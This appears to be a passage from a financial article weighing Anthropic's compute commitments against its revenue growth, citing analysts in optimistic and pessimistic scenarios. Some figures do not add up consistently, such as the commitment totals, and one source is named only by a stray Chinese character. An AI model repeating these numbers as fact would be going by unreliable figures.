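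Anthropic needs revenue to grow by about 25% a quarter, or 8% a month, to keep compute costs at 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Growth was well above that rate in October, at 14%, and in the third quarter, at 47%, but compute spending grew even faster in the third quarter.

In the optimistic case, demand for Claude is still far from its limit. Anthropic's products account for less than 0.1% of its Fortune 500 customers' total costs on average, according to 许.

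Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic can afford the commitments. He compares $500 billion of commitments with annualised revenue of $80 billion, a multiple of about six. OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion when its annualised revenue was $20 billion, a multiple of 70. The full $900.9 billion would raise Anthropic's multiple to about 11, still far below OpenAI's. He adds that Anthropic gets a lot of capacity for the money. A recent deal with the data centre company Nscale cost about $100 billion per gigawatt, and at that price $500 billion would buy only five gigawatts. Parekh gives Anthropic's planned capacity as 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028.

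In the pessimistic case, demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation. Williams considers this possible and thinks Anthropic could then struggle to meet its commitments, which require annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The payments expected by the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year. Anthropic would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year to keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, or about $221 billion to keep it at 48 cents. Both figures are more than twice October's run rate.

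PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes would lower his valuation of Anthropic by about 11%, from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion, if the company spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up. MarketWatch notes that the $447.5 billion then due by the end of 2030 was below that threshold. Adding all of the $150 billion to $175 billion outside the stated total would bring it to about $600 billion or slightly more, but some of those payments may come later.

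A fall of 11% looks mild for a company that would owe another $449 billion after 2030 and whose customers had stopped increasing their spending. Cutting back on experiments would save Anthropic little, because it would still have to pay for the machines. It would have to find other users for the capacity, renegotiate the contracts or wait for the leases to end.
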